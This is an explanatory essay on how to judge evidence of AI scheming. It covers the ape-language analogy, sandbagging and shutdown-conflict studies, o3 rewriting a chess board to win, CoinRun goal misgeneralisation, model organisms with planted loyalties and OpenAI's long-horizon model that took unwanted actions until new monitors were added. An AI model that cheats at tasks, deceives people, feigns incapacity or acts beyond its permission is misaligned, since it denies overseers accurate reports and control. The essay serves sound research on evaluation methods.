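Base models sometimes seem to recognise who is writing. One writer on AI evaluation collected two reports of this. In one, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler used GPT-4's base model to help with a draft, and it repeatedly attributed the text to him. In the other, a model continued a programmer's draft blog post and produced a link to the place where she stored her drafts, with her name in it. Few test designers would have thought to look for this, and chat models often decline to guess who wrote a text.

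However, the reports omit how often the models named the wrong person. If one output in 1,000 contains an impressive coincidence, someone who reads 10,000 outputs will find about ten examples even if the model has no special ability. A fair test would give the model unpublished passages by many writers and count both its right and wrong guesses.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI compare this kind of evidence with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), examines research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. The chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan, but her observers did not work out how often she would produce such an apt combination by chance.

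The psychologist Herb Terrace later documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been cueing Nim's signs without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and only repeated a demand for an orange. Terrace's analysis supported the simpler explanation that the apes had learned to keep signing until they got what they wanted.

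Summerfield and colleagues find similar problems in research on AI. According to one widely repeated story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind to get the worker to solve a test meant to block computer programs. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on GPT-4's behalf. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, experimenters told models to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and the models did, which we'd also expect from models that simply follow instructions.

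The evidence can also be strong for one model and weak for another. In a study of cheating at chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, and DeepSeek R1 tried this in 8%. Summerfield and colleagues therefore accept that o3 often cheated. But the study also counted unexpected moves as cheating, and these may just have been bad moves.

They also suggest a control for experiments that give a model conflicting goals, such as solving every problem "at all costs" and shutting itself down. An experimenter could create the same kind of conflict with desserts by telling the model to recommend one and then saying that another is better. If the model wavered just as often over the desserts, its hesitation to shut down would be poor evidence of a drive to survive.

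Most of the criticised studies used invented scenarios, so the criticism applies to laboratory tests as well as field observation. Neither an unusual transcript that someone happened to notice nor a story written to provoke a behaviour can show how often that behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

### When one example is enough

A researcher who worked on several of the criticised studies agreed with much of the paper, but replied that the need for controls depends on the claim. A claim that a model has a tendency needs a control, because instructions can easily produce almost any tendency. One success can be good evidence of a capability if the behaviour is too sophisticated to be luck. When the aim is to find holes in a developer's training, a single failure disproves the claim that the model always follows its rules.

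One transcript can disprove a claim that a model always behaves a certain way, but it can't settle a claim about a rate, such as a developer's claim that a failure occurs less than once in a million replies. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to a tennis player who wrongly calls an opponent's serve out. The player may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and we'd need to see more calls to find out which.

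The two sides disagree more about language. Summerfield and colleagues object to describing a model as "pretending" or "willing" to cause harm, because a model can play many roles, and playing a gangster doesn't show that an actor wants to hurt anyone. The researcher replied that this comparison supports the language, since a character in a play does have beliefs and desires. Most users meet the same character, the default assistant, so its beliefs and desires matter for safety even if the underlying network has none.

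Summerfield and colleagues would still allow such words, and they show how to give one of them a testable meaning. They say deception requires an agent to mislead someone with false information while knowing the truth. An experimenter could therefore ask the model the same question when it has no reason to mislead anyone. If it still gives the false answer, a mistake is the simpler explanation.

Too much caution can also mislead researchers. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are?* describes how behaviourists once studied simple acts such as pressing a lever, while naturalists who saw sophisticated behaviour in the wild usually attributed it to instinct. Neither group explained animals' behaviour in terms of beliefs or intentions, partly because they feared treating animals as human. Scientists have since found complex cognition in crows, octopuses and honey bees.

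### Using behaviour to guide the search inside

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, propose combining observation with research into a model's internals. In their method, "ecologically sensitive behavioral analysis", researchers first record how a model behaves as its circumstances change. They can vary its weights, its standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use, or how much of the earlier conversation it can see. They then use the results to decide what to look for inside the network.

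They borrow an example from research on weakly electric fish, which produce an electric field and sense nearby objects by the distortions in it. Experimenters had studied the fish by applying electrical signals to the whole body. When scientists watched the fish hunting, they realised that such signals came mainly from other fish, while prey affected only a small area. They then tried more localised signals and discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

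A similar approach could help interpret probes. A probe might find an internal signal that tracks whether a statement is true, but this doesn't establish that the model believes the statement. The model might only "accept" it, meaning treat it as good enough to act on. Beliefs should respond to evidence, while acceptance also depends on what is at stake. An experimenter could keep the evidence the same and make an error more harmful. If the model stopped relying on the statement, acceptance would be the better explanation.

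Friedman and Duede want such experiments to be "severe tests", which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. They accept that a result from one context may not hold in another, and expect progress to be gradual. Their two examples from language models don't yet show the full method, because both rely on behaviour alone. One links story-like writing to hallucination, and the other reports that models' stated views shift after long reading or debate. The research on copying is a more complete example, because researchers started from an observed habit and found the mechanism behind it.

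### How much can a clean sample prove?

Suppose a developer checks N independent replies and finds no failures. If each reply fails with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes the chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. For 100,000 replies, the bound is 3 failures per 100,000. A system that handles a billion turns could fail 30,000 times at that rate.

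| Replies checked, with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a billion turns at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 300 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. The bound means that if the true rate were higher, a sample this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. This is not the same as a 95% chance that the true rate is below the bound.

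The calculation is valid only if the developer would notice every failure. If a grader catches only one failure in ten, the bound rises tenfold, to 300,000 failures in a billion turns. The trials must also be independent. If the 100,000 replies came from 5,000 long conversations and failures tended to cluster in a few of them, the developer would have closer to 5,000 independent trials, and the bound would be 0.06% of conversations.

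Even if these assumptions are true, the bound applies only to the distribution the replies came from, so it may not hold once the traffic changes.

### The right behaviour for the wrong goal

A larger sample lowers the bound on the failure rate, but it may not help us learn what a system is trying to do. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent seemed to seek coins but had learned to run to the right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, explains that the coin provides the only reward. A computer generates the levels, so developers can train and test an agent on as many as they like.

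*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always next to the right-hand wall, then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. The paper counted it separately from capability failures, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

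Bayes' rule shows why success on the original levels could not reveal the problem. Let G be the hypothesis that the agent seeks the coin and R the hypothesis that it runs to the right. Then

$$\frac{P(G \mid \text{data})}{P(R \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid G)}{P(\text{data} \mid R)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(R)}$$

When the coin is always at the far right, an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that runs right would make the same moves. The likelihood ratio is therefore one, so a million more successes would leave the odds between the two hypotheses unchanged. Moving the coin makes the test more severe. If a coin-seeking agent would pass a visible coin 5% of the time and a right-running agent would do so 90% of the time, seeing the agent pass the coin once multiplies the odds in favour of the right-running hypothesis by 18.

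The results still need a control. In another version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a simple program that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The agent's success rate is therefore weak evidence that it had partly learned the intended goal. Its small lead may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The agent also ran past coins and got stuck jumping against the right-hand wall with a coin visible behind it.

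More varied training can solve the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last 20% of each level could find coins anywhere. That modest amount of variety was enough, which is encouraging, but the experimenters already knew to vary the coin's position. A language model's training contains many more such coincidences, and nobody has a full list. For instance, correct answers and convincing ones earn the same approval unless the person judging them can tell the difference.

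### Stress tests and damaged models

Stress tests create situations in which different goals would lead to different actions. They can also reveal failures too rare to appear in a sample of normal use. To predict how often such a failure will happen in normal use, developers also need to know how often the tested situations occur there. The prediction may still be wrong if the model detects the test and behaves differently.

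To test whether their methods would detect a hidden fault, researchers also build "model organisms", models they deliberately train to have a fault, such as a secret loyalty. In 2026, a team of alignment researchers reported that this training often damages a model in other ways. Most of the altered models they tested did about as well as before on MMLU, the test of knowledge. But they were worse at following instructions, less consistent in their preferences and worse at predicting ordinary web text. One model trained to defer to users used its private reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%.

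Some of the altered models also mentioned details from their training documents, which described a fictional AI model and laboratory. The models mentioned one or the other in 15.2% of 18,584 completions. In a sample of 300 of these mentions, 41% had nothing to do with the prompt. A method that detects such a model may work only because the model often mentions its training material.

Another group generated many texts with each altered model, then ranked them by how much more probable they were under that model than under a normal one. The planted behaviour often appeared among the top 10 or 100 texts. A fault that developed in ordinary training might not show up this way.

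The evidence of general damage is less certain. One of the builders of the models with faulty reasoning said the team had trained them with a new template that left reasoning out, which probably caused the problem. The builder added that the team's main results came from other models. Another researcher thought the altered models were still about as good at being assistants as before, but had quirks that were too obvious. The original study was also exploratory and lasted two or three weeks. The leaks are its most worrying result, because they directly affect how well a detection method appears to work.

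### A failure that only use revealed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that could work by itself for very long periods. During limited, monitored use by staff, the model took unwanted actions of kinds that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. It was more persistent than earlier models, which usually stopped when they hit an obstacle.

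Small risks add up over a long task, so a short test can easily miss them. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, so the risk may also rise as a task goes on. Checking actions one at a time isn't enough, because a series of steps that each look acceptable can still lead to an outcome nobody would approve.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows a whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and kept monitoring the model.

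This is OpenAI's own account, and it leaves out how often the failures occurred. The new tests also came from failures people had already noticed, so they can't show what else the model might do on a new kind of task.
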